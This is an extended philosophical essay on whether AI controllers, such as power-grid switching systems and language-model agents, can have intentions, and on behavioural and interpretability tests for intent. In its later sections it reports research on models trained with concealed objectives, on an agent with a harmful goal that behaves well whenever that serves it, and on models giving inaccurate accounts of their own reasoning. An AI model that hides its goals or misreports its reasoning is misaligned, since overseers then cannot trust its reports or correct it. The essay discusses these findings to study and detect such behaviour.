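The American philosopher John Searle thought that any theory implying that thermostats have beliefs must be wrong. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) presents an argument that applies to every program, since a program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shape. Searle imagined himself in a locked room, answering questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching one string of characters with another. People outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Following a program is therefore not enough for understanding, or for any state that is really about something. Merely running the program on a computer doesn't supply what is missing, because the same program could run on water pipes. Searle concluded that a computer's symbols are about things only because people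 write and read them that way, so the machine's intentionality is derived from people's original intentionality.

When critics suggested connecting the computer to cameras and limbs, Searle imagined himself inside the robot, still matching symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera and others moved an arm. The example also applies to the grid. A man in a sealed room receives strips of digits, looks up rules and passes other digits out. He doesn't know that the incoming digits are line loadings and the outgoing ones open breakers. When a district loses power, he did not intend it, because he doesn't know the district exists. If a computer then takes over his job, Searle would say that it could not have intended the outage either. Only the engineers had purposes here, and as Searle put it, "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

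Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. People who already agree with Searle find this persuasive. Others think the man has become the hardware for a second system, and that he can't reliably tell whether that system understands Chinese.

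Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacked the idea of original intentionality instead. He began with a coin tester in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the tester into a certain state, and if a worthless slug puts it into the same state, the tester has made a mistake. The tester is then sent to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal as a quarter. If its new owners choose it to detect that coin, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the tester has changed. Searle could agree, because this is a clear case of derived intentionality.

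Dennett then described someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots. It may take up projects that harm the sleeper. Dennett argued that if the robot's aims are second-hand because it was built for somebody else's ends, human aims are second-hand too, since natural selection built people as machines for preserving genes. People can ignore that purpose and adopt others, but the robot, as described, can also do this.

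An obvious objection is that human purposes cannot derive from genes, because genes have none. Dennett agreed that genes are stupid and that natural selection represents nothing, but held that it still favours designs for some reasons rather than others. His robot example seems to show that a thing made for someone's purposes could come to have its own. It is less effective against Searle's Chinese room argument, which was about programs, not origins. Searle allowed that something other than a brain might have the causal powers that produce intentionality, and called this an empirical question. The weakness in his position is that he did not describe these powers in a way that would let anyone look for them in a controller.

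### Goals that come from a history

Several philosophers accept that some goals are a system's own and others only assigned, but deny that biology or consciousness makes the difference. They start from the idea that whatever pursues a goal can succeed or fail. A heart, unlike a glacier, can fail, and its standard of success doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Ruth Millikan built a theory of meaning on functions of this kind. Learning, like natural selection, preserves behaviour because of its past effects, so it too can give a system standards that no designer assigned.

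Fred Dretske held that action requires learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates his conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, and it learns this partly because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. According to Dennett, Dretske told him that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it left the factory but could acquire it through learning.

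Butlin argues that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a well-known program that labels photographs, meets them without pursuing anything. In supervised learning, the method that produced it, a program receives the right answer for each example, and its own answer has no effect on which example comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions change what it will face later, and the learning process takes account of this. In one common version, called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it moves that estimate in the direction of the error

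$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount, as before, and $Q(s',a')$ is what the program expects to earn from the state it has reached, $s'$, if it makes its best move there, $a'$.

Suppose that switching off a line brings an immediate reward of −1 but leads to a state with an estimated value of 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the old estimate for switching off the line was 2, the error is −1 + 9 − 2 = 6. The estimate rises, and the controller becomes more likely to switch off the line because of the consequences of doing so. Butlin holds that a system is an agent only if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to their consequences in this way.

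On this account the relay has no goals, and neither does the optimiser, because programmers gave it its model of the grid and it learned nothing. The trained switching policy does have goals, even after engineers stop it from learning further. Davidson's theory suggested nearly the opposite order, with the optimiser close to acting for a reason and the trained policy more like a habit. The theories differ because Davidson's concerns how a system reaches a decision now, while this one concerns why it makes decisions of that sort at all. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, brings them closer by reserving "action for reasons" for reinforcement learners that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead.

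The theory also bears on whose mistake the blackout in the worked case was. A policy trained with the penalty of 150 would succeed by the standard of its own training when it disconnected the district, and fail only by the engineers' standard. The optimiser has no standard except the engineers', which leaves the question of whether to judge it by the number they entered or the one they meant to enter.

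Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period, when a state's meaning is supposed to become fixed so that later errors can count as errors. Dennett's counterexample was a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes other eggs out of the nest with an obvious purpose it has had no chance to learn. Dretske was willing to deny that there are innate beliefs, while Millikan can explain the purpose by natural selection among the cuckoo's ancestors.

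A different difficulty matters more for grids, because researchers train some switching policies by imitation. Suppose one policy learns by trial and error, and a second learns to copy it perfectly through supervised learning. Both would open the same breakers in every situation, yet Butlin says that only the first is an agent. He can reply that the two need different explanations, since only the first acts as it does because of what it learned itself about consequences. That is reasonable for explaining why a controller acts, but the distinction would be of no use to a system operator who has to supervise both.

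### Life and experience

Some philosophers think that learning is still not enough, because nothing is at stake for the learner. Hans Jonas argued along these lines against the engineers of the 1940s and 1950s who found purposes in feedback devices. On this view, a system can have a purpose only if some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself, and that requires that it has to keep acting to go on existing. A bacterium, for example, soon dies if it stops taking in food. A controller does not maintain itself, and its computer will go on existing whether or not the district has power, so the outcomes are good or bad only for others.

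This captures a real difference between organisms and present machines, but its second step is doubtful. People pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, and sometimes goals that kill them. Defenders can reply that only a living being could come to have such goals, but they then have to explain why. Dennett's robot makes that difficult, because it must look for energy and avoid damage for as long as it runs. If the switching controller had a battery that it had to recharge or stop working, it would have something like a need, but it is hard to see how that would bear on whether its purpose in cutting off the district was to relieve a line.

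Another view is that a machine would need consciousness to have intent. Nothing in the coin tester's physical make-up settles whether its state is about American quarters, Panamanian coins or any disc of that weight. But when a person thinks about a quarter, there seems to be a definite fact about what she has in mind, and she seems to know it by introspection. If a thought needs experience to be definite, then a system with no experiences has no definite thoughts, and therefore no intentions with a definite object. Searle later took the related position, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), that a mental state must at least be of a kind that could become conscious.

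But people have intentions that they are not conscious of. A system operator who has decided to open a breaker at noon still intends to do so while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. Searle could say that her intention counts because it can come to mind, but it is unclear how an experience she is not having makes her present state about that breaker. Dennett rejected this starting point and thought that even in people there is sometimes no deeper fact about which of two well-supported interpretations is right. Many readers find this hard to believe about their own thoughts. If the consciousness view is correct, though, nobody can tell whether a controller has intentions without knowing which machines are conscious, and there is no accepted test for that.

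### A model and the character it plays

A language-model agent can write "I intend to open line 4", which no relay or optimiser does. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, advise against taking such sentences at face value. Training teaches a language model to continue text. Its builders supply a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character would. Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The model need not have settled on an object at the start, as a person would have.

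The same thing could happen in a control room. Suppose the agent reports at 9 a.m. that it has decided which line to switch off at noon, but doesn't name the line. If rerunning its next reply would produce a different line, the agent had no intention about a particular line in Bratman's sense, because nothing in it was going to settle which line was switched off. Once the agent writes "line 4" in its notes and rereads them before each later step, the note settles which line it will switch off.

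In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that agents with records of this sort have beliefs and desires on the leading philosophical theories, including Dennett's. In the systems they discuss, a language model stores observations and plans as text and consults them when it acts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more cautious about chatbots. They argue that the models represent the world internally, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

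These positions conflict less than they seem to. A performer who plays a murderer on stage has other aims, which keep him from killing anyone. A language model playing a grid operator has no known aims of that kind to hold it back, and if its builders have connected it to a breaker, its commands will operate that breaker. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that an agent acting out a part can do real damage. If the character's goals predict the commands through a whole shift, Dennett would have little reason not to attribute beliefs and desires. But he should attribute them to the combination of model, instructions and notes, because new instructions could give the same model quite different ones.

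The other theories disagree about the agent much as they did about simpler controllers. For Searle, fluent text makes no difference, and the agent is not alive in Jonas's sense. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs never affected its later inputs in training. Companies now routinely add reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, so his argument no longer excludes the models that engineers would use in controller 4, and may now support calling them agents.

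### Evidence from inside a model

Anyone at the grid company can read an optimiser's objective, which is a formula, but nobody can read a neural network that way, and its behaviour may fit several descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse heading for cheese in a maze, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that no measure of goal pursuit can be objective, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett also thought that several interpretations could fit equally well, but he would insist that how well each one fits is an objective matter.

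Evidence about a model's internal workings can rule out some of these descriptions. It can also help answer Davidson's question of whether an agent acted on a reason or merely had one. If researchers can find the activity that represents the cost of the outage, change it, and see the agent choose the generator instead, they have good evidence that the cost was the agent's reason. If they suppress its representation of homes losing power and it still disconnects the district, it was probably not aiming to cut power to the homes.

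Experiments of this kind already work on small problems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, it had active representations of words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending, and when they inserted another word, it usually wrote a line that led up to it. The model was therefore choosing earlier words to reach a later one, which is a modest case of taking means to an end. No engineer had programmed it to plan. The paper also gives a reason to distrust a model's explanations of itself. When the model was asked how it had added two numbers, its answer described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal computation had combined a rough estimate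 of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

Researchers can manipulate whether a model describes an output as intended. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put an out-of-place word in a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted a representation of the word into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on a check of its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the check was easy to manipulate, and in a related test the best models detected an inserted concept only about a fifth of the time.

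Finding an unknown goal is harder than confirming a suspected one. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This is encouraging for a grid company that can get full access to its controller, though researchers had planted the aim and the teams knew there was something to find.

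The methods have serious gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some researchers train a second program to detect goal pursuit from a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard cite one such program, which learned to distinguish systems trained with sparse feedback from systems trained with dense feedback. Treating this as the difference between having goals and lacking them is a further assumption.

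In a December 2026 statement of its priorities, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that it had lowered that ambition to concentrate on safety work that could be useful fairly soon. Translating internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. An investigator could reasonably treat a translation such as "disconnect the district because it is cheaper" as a lead to test by changing the model's internal state or its inputs, but not yet as a record of what the agent intended.

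Better tools would not settle every dispute. Searle could accept all these findings and still say that the representations are about rabbits and breakers only because researchers interpret them that way. Dennett thought that an internal state counts as a representation because of its role in guiding behaviour, so for him the same findings would explain why the intentional stance works.

### Intent, consciousness and moral status

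McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time, since the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". This advice is useful here because people often assume that intent, consciousness and moral status go together. A controller has intent if it acts in order to bring something about. It is conscious if it has any experiences. It has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, not only for its owners or the people it supplies.

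A newborn baby in pain is conscious and has moral status but has formed no plan, so a being can have both without intent. The case for saying that the optimiser aims at low cost rests on its predictions, its objective and how they lead to its orders, none of which is a reason to think that it feels something when a line overloads. A grid company could conclude that its controller cut off the district on purpose and still correct or replace it without wronging it.

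Some theories connect intention, consciousness and moral status. If intentionality requires consciousness, then a controller with real intentions is also conscious, though a conscious controller might still intend nothing. On some accounts of wellbeing, a life goes better when its desires are satisfied, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent with desires might have wellbeing even if it is not conscious. Most people who think that moral status depends on the capacity to feel would reject this. They would want evidence that a switching controller can feel before they worried about its welfare, and evidence that it chose the outage as a means to an end would not show that.

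## Testing a controller for intent from its behaviour

Dennett argues that a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent predicts what it does. If he is right, engineers can measure the extent to which a controller has goals by recording its decisions and checking how well an assumed goal predicts them. Computer scientists have developed several such measures. But even if a controller reliably pursues low costs, it may not have cut off a district on purpose, so other researchers have tried to define intent itself in a way that experiments can test.

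### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A device explanation is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system does whatever best serves it, apart from occasional errors. If both kinds of explanation start out equally credible, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

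where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average over all the device rules.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving on a small board with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, each move could depend only on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. Under the agent explanation, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times more probable. The agent explanation also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple device would hardly ever get there. The researchers chose the triangle's moves, so these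 results describe the pattern of movement and not anything inside the triangle.

Orseau and his colleagues point out that a thermostat is a borderline case between device and agent, since "start heating if it is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. An under-frequency relay is similar. The optimiser counts as an agent, because a device rule for it would have to list an order for every combination of demand, prices and line limits, while its goal fits into one formula. Something that never plans can also count as an agent. Part of the Go program AlphaGo is a network that picks a move from the position without looking ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well. A trained switching policy might count as an agent for the same reason.

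The comparison is complicated because a device rule can contain a planner. "Work out which action best serves this goal, then take it" is a rule from inputs to outputs, and it is longer than the goal alone only by the length of the planning program. If simplicity means short length, the device explanation is therefore never much less simple than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device rules for the computing time they need. Agent explanations would still have no penalty for planning time, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and to compensate they propose a heavier penalty on the length of the goal. The result depends on how the observer sets these penalties, and they describe it as a subjective probability.

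### Scoring the pursuit of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score instead of a choice between two labels. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\,\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

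Here $\pi$ is the controller's policy and $U$ is the goal under test, expressed as a function that gives better outcomes higher numbers. $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the controller observes before making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. An imaginary controller with policy $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ pursues $U$ with a given level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The set $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ contains such policies for every level of success.

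The first logarithm measures how well the imaginary controller predicts the real decision, and the second measures how well a blind guess would do. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages the difference over what the real controller does, the sum adds these differences across its decisions, and the maximum selects the level of success at which the imaginary controller predicts best. MEG therefore measures how much assuming the goal improves prediction over guessing.

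In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. The paper uses natural logarithms. In bits (base 2), the scores are 0.28 and 1.

With three options, the maximum score is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. The controller in the worked case reaches it when the goal under test is low cost with the penalty as entered, because a perfect cost-minimiser would certainly disconnect the district. But a faulty controller that always disconnects the district also scores 1.58 in this one situation, so testers have to vary the conditions to tell the two apart. Suppose the generator costs 6,000 in half of the test hours and 3,000 in the rest. The cost-minimising controller switches to the generator when it costs 3,000 and still scores 1.58. The faulty controller makes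 the cheapest choice only half the time, and its score falls to about 0.54.

The score can also mislead because a controller that always does the worst thing for a goal is as predictable as one that always does the best. Under the penalty that the engineers meant to enter, disconnecting the district is the worst of the three options, so the controller in the worked case also scores 1.58 for the engineers' real objective. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance. Anyone using MEG to check whether a controller serves its purpose should include the sign.

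Success at an easy task is weak evidence that a controller is pursuing a goal. In an experiment with a small simulated landscape, the score of the best policy for reaching a target area fell as the area grew, because more policies reach a large target. A controller that keeps a lightly loaded grid within its limits would also score low, since almost any action would have kept it there. Investigators would learn more from hours when the grid was under strain.

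### Lookup tables and observers

A MEG score depends only on how often the controller takes each action in each situation. Suppose engineers run the optimiser on every combination of demand, price and line limit in the test, and store its orders in a table. A second controller that looks up the orders in this table would behave identically and also score 1.58, although it compares no costs and predicts nothing.

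Someone who thinks that pursuing a goal requires planning will see this as a refutation. Dennett could accept it, because attributing the goal predicts both controllers' behaviour equally well. The result matters particularly for trained policies, since Ashton and Franklin describe a finished policy as only looking up an action for the current state. The two controllers behave differently when engineers correct the penalty or try a situation that is missing from the table, because only the optimiser adapts. MEG applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions might distinguish a real goal from one that happened to fit.

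The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of conditions. Any controller that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would mean little. But if investigators leave out the variable that a controller really pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

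Rajcic and Søgaard hold that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system, and they add some cases that are hard to score. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so wandering and determined pursuit look the same. In another, two mice compete for one piece of cheese and each watches what the other does. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the standard models do not allow, and the known fixes become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This second case matters more for power grids, where many controllers respond to one another's actions.

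Their general point is correct, but it weakens the case for MEG less than it might seem to, because MacDermott and colleagues already recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Two engineers who agree on the variables, the goal and the test conditions will calculate the same number, as they would for the average load on a line. They can still disagree about whether they chose the right variables, and they have no formula for deciding.

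Even a reliable score would not show whether a controller was pursuing a result as an end or as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a controller can influence a later result only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier one. If cutting off customers were the only way to relieve a line, a controller that reliably relieved the line would score at least as high for cutting off customers, so investigators need a different kind of test to find out why it acted.

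### What a definition of intent should cover

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew up conditions for such a definition, mostly from English and American criminal law. That version has twelve. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work from a later list of seven:

1. The agent foresaw that its action could cause the result.
2. The result need only have seemed possible to the agent, not likely.
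3. What matters is the agent's own view of causes and chances, even if it is wrong.
4. A failed attempt can be as intentional as a successful one.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it.
6. An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it does not want.
7. An agent intends a future result of a future action only if it is committed to taking that action.

The second condition covers actions that are unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. If low odds ruled out intent, people could attempt unlikely crimes without blame. The fifth and seventh conditions resemble Bratman's demands on plans, and the sixth covers oblique intent.

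Ashton's own definition of direct intent is broad. The agent must have had a choice, must have been able to observe or infer the result, and must have foreseen that its action could cause it. It must also either have aimed at the result or have had an alternative that it judged less likely to cause it. This last condition covers nearly every foreseen harm that the agent could have avoided. Ashton defends it with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and can hardly deny having aimed to hurt them. The definition is a sensible precaution for designers who want a controller to avoid harm, but it goes too far as an account of aiming because it counts most side effects as directly intended.

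### Two formal definitions

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The paper describes the agent's situation with variables, equations for how each variable depends on others, probabilities for what the agent is unsure about, and a utility function. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

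Their definition has two steps. An agent intends to affect some variables if an alternative action would become at least as good once those variables were sure to take the values that the agent's own action would give them. It intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect that variable and the value is the best of those it considers possible. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung in a dangerous operation, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, and she intended the patient to survive.

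Ward and colleagues found two faults in the second step. They illustrate both with a program that recommends videos and gets a reward whenever its user watches. The program can choose a video that the user will like, but sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the program. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, even though it cannot influence it. The definition also implies that the program does not intend the viewing it caused by choosing a suitable video, because that was not the best possible outcome, even though the program chose the video to get that viewing.

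The replacement definition drops the requirement that the outcome be the best one. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intended them to grow. If the watering also makes the floor wet, guaranteeing a wet floor would give her no reason to stop watering, so she did not intend to wet the floor.

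In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent followed, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, $U$ its utilities and $Y$ a set of outcomes. Let $W$ contain the settings in which the guarantee applies, where a setting is one way in which everything outside the agent's control might turn out. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi|W}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility that the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$, in the settings in $W$, were guaranteed to be the same as under $\pi$. A minimality condition also requires the inequality to fail for any smaller choice $Y'\subsetneq Y$ or $W'\subsetneq W$, so the agent intended the outcomes in $Y$ only if every one of them is needed to make the alternative as good.

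The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, but wouldn't give if she got only one of these. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives but which doesn't affect her decision. The settings exclude outcomes that are due to luck. In an hour when a storm would have blacked out the district whatever the controller did, the controller did not intentionally cause the blackout.

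### The worked case

In the worked case, utility is the negative of cost, so an alternative is "just as good" if it costs no more than the 4,500 the controller incurred by disconnecting the district. The table gives the cost of each alternative when different outcomes are guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Start the generator | Do nothing | Did the controller intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 20,000 | |
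| The line stays within its limit | 6,000 | 0 | Yes |
| The district is dark | 10,500 | 4,500 | Yes |
| The district's traffic lights fail | 6,000 | 20,000 | No |

If the district is certain to lose power whatever the controller does, its 30 megawatts of demand are gone and the line is safe. Doing nothing then incurs only the 4,500 penalty for lost supply. That is exactly as good as disconnecting the district, so the controller intended the outage. The outage was a means of relieving the line rather than an end, since it carried a penalty itself.

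If only the failure of the traffic lights is certain, the line still overloads unless the controller acts, and the alternatives still cost 6,000 and 20,000, so the controller did not intend the lights to fail. If its model includes the lights and predicts their failure, the controller has oblique intent, which Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out. If its model omits the lights, the controller did not foresee their failure and had no intent of any kind towards it. A controller with a poorer model of the world therefore intends less of the harm it does, which is a good reason not to judge its builders by its intent alone.

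Whether the controller counts as intending the blackout depends on how finely the model describes it. Suppose one variable records the demand removed from the line and another records whether customers have power. If only the removal of demand is guaranteed, doing nothing has no cost, so the controller intended the removal. If only the loss of power is guaranteed, the demand stays on the line and still overloads it. Doing nothing then costs 24,500 and using the generator costs 10,500, so the loss of power counts as a side effect.

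Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem in which hitting one man stops a runaway trolley before it reaches five others. The person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both.

The formal definition therefore does not solve the problem of closeness that troubled philosophers in the case of Terror Bomber, but it does make the disagreement specific. Ward and colleagues apply their definition to the agent's own model, and engineers can read an optimiser's model. Usually a single number, the megawatts disconnected, appears in both the equation for the line and the penalty. Removing the demand and cutting off the customers are then the same variable in the model, so the optimiser intended both or neither.

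The answer also depends on which alternatives the investigators consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Suppose investigators in the worked case compare disconnecting the district only with starting the generator. Guaranteeing darkness no longer makes the alternative as good, because the generator would then cost 10,500. Guaranteeing that nobody has to pay for the generator does make it as good, if the model lists that payment separately. On this comparison, the controller intended to save 6,000 and did not intend the darkness. This description and the earlier one both seem true, but a report that gave only this one would leave out what most people want to know. Investigators should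 include doing nothing among the alternatives, because it was a real option for the controller.

### Testing without knowing the objective

These calculations use the controller's costs, which nobody can read directly from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition. Investigators fix an outcome in the controller's surroundings and watch whether the controller changes its policy. If it does, and fixing a smaller set of outcomes would not have had that effect, the controller intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the controller always responds to such changes with the best available policy and departs from a baseline policy only for a strict gain.

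The second requirement matters in the worked case. Once the darkness is certain, disconnecting the district and doing nothing both cost 4,500, so an optimiser may choose either. If it still disconnects the district, the investigators will wrongly conclude that it did not intend the darkness. They could prevent this by adding a charge of 1 for operating the breaker. The optimiser would still disconnect the district in the original case, at a cost of 4,501 against 6,000, but would do nothing if the darkness were guaranteed.

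Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin. In ordinary training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained this way kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, a case of goal misgeneralisation. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for running to the right. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. The definition requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, but they did not do this because there were too many.

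They also tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that later models have long since overtaken. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another demonstration, the researchers instructed it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already said "banana", and carried on if the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the conversation towards "monkey" and moved on to bananas once the user had said it, as one would expect if it intended the means as well as the end.

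The test worked less well in one demonstration. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was certain.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so the test was not fair. The same doubt applies to the more convincing examples, because anything a tester tells a language model may also change how it understands the request.

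### Newer language-model agents

Testers need to be careful with added sentences, as an experiment from October 2026 shows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted one sentence at each of 240 points partway through agents' written reasoning. Depending on the condition, the sentence asserted that the agent's second choice was the correct move, backed its first choice, or was neutral and named no action. It didn't change the agent's surroundings or guarantee any outcome. The less probable the agent's current choice was, the more easily the sentence favouring the second choice redirected it, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between confidence and susceptibility.

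If an investigator tells a grid agent that the district is already dark and it then chooses differently, she should check how firm its first choice was and whether a neutral sentence of similar length also changes it. A better method would be to change the simulated grid so that the agent learns this from its usual tools, in the same form as any other reading.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares what agents do with the best possible policy and also examines their internal representations. It gives two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. An agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal, and an agent with a harmful goal may behave well whenever that serves it. The second reason is more worrying for a grid company, since no number of good results in a simulator would rule it out.

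Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that partly solves the problem of skill. It first measures a model's abilities, then works out the best result the model could achieve with them and compares this with its actual result. The shortfall suggests how much of its ability the model was not using.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a second program that saw only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This shows that raw weights are a poor place to look for a goal. It is weaker evidence against studying a network's activity while it works, as the rhyming experiments on Claude did.

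### The relay and the fixed policy

An under-frequency relay shows why the definition refers to policies rather than actions. The relay follows the same rule at every frequency, and its action changes only because its input does. A careless tester could hold the frequency at 50 hertz, see that the breaker stays closed, and wrongly conclude that the relay opens it in order to restore the frequency.

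A proper test keeps the current frequency reading low while guaranteeing that the frequency will recover, for example by arranging for a large battery to restore it a moment later. A controller that acted in order to restore the frequency, and could take the battery into account, would then have no reason to disconnect anyone. The relay still opens its breaker, so it did not intend the recovery. Engineers who knew about the battery might well lower the relay's threshold, but the adaptation and the intention would then be theirs.

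A trained switching policy has a fixed rule too, once its training is over. If engineers retrained it in a simulator where the district's demand always vanishes without any action, it would probably learn to leave the breaker alone. In that case, the training process and the policy together form the system that adapts. This fits Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that such a policy has intent only in combination with its training environment.

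Ward and colleagues were less strict with CoinRun. The agent they credited with intending to get the coin was already trained, and it moved differently because the coin was in a different place. Strictly speaking, its rule stayed the same and only the input changed, as when the relay reads a normal frequency. The agent still differs greatly from the relay, because it reached coins in many positions and the relay has only one response. But that difference is better evidence of goal pursuit, of the kind that Orseau's comparison or MEG measures, than of intent under the behavioural definition.

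### What the tests assume

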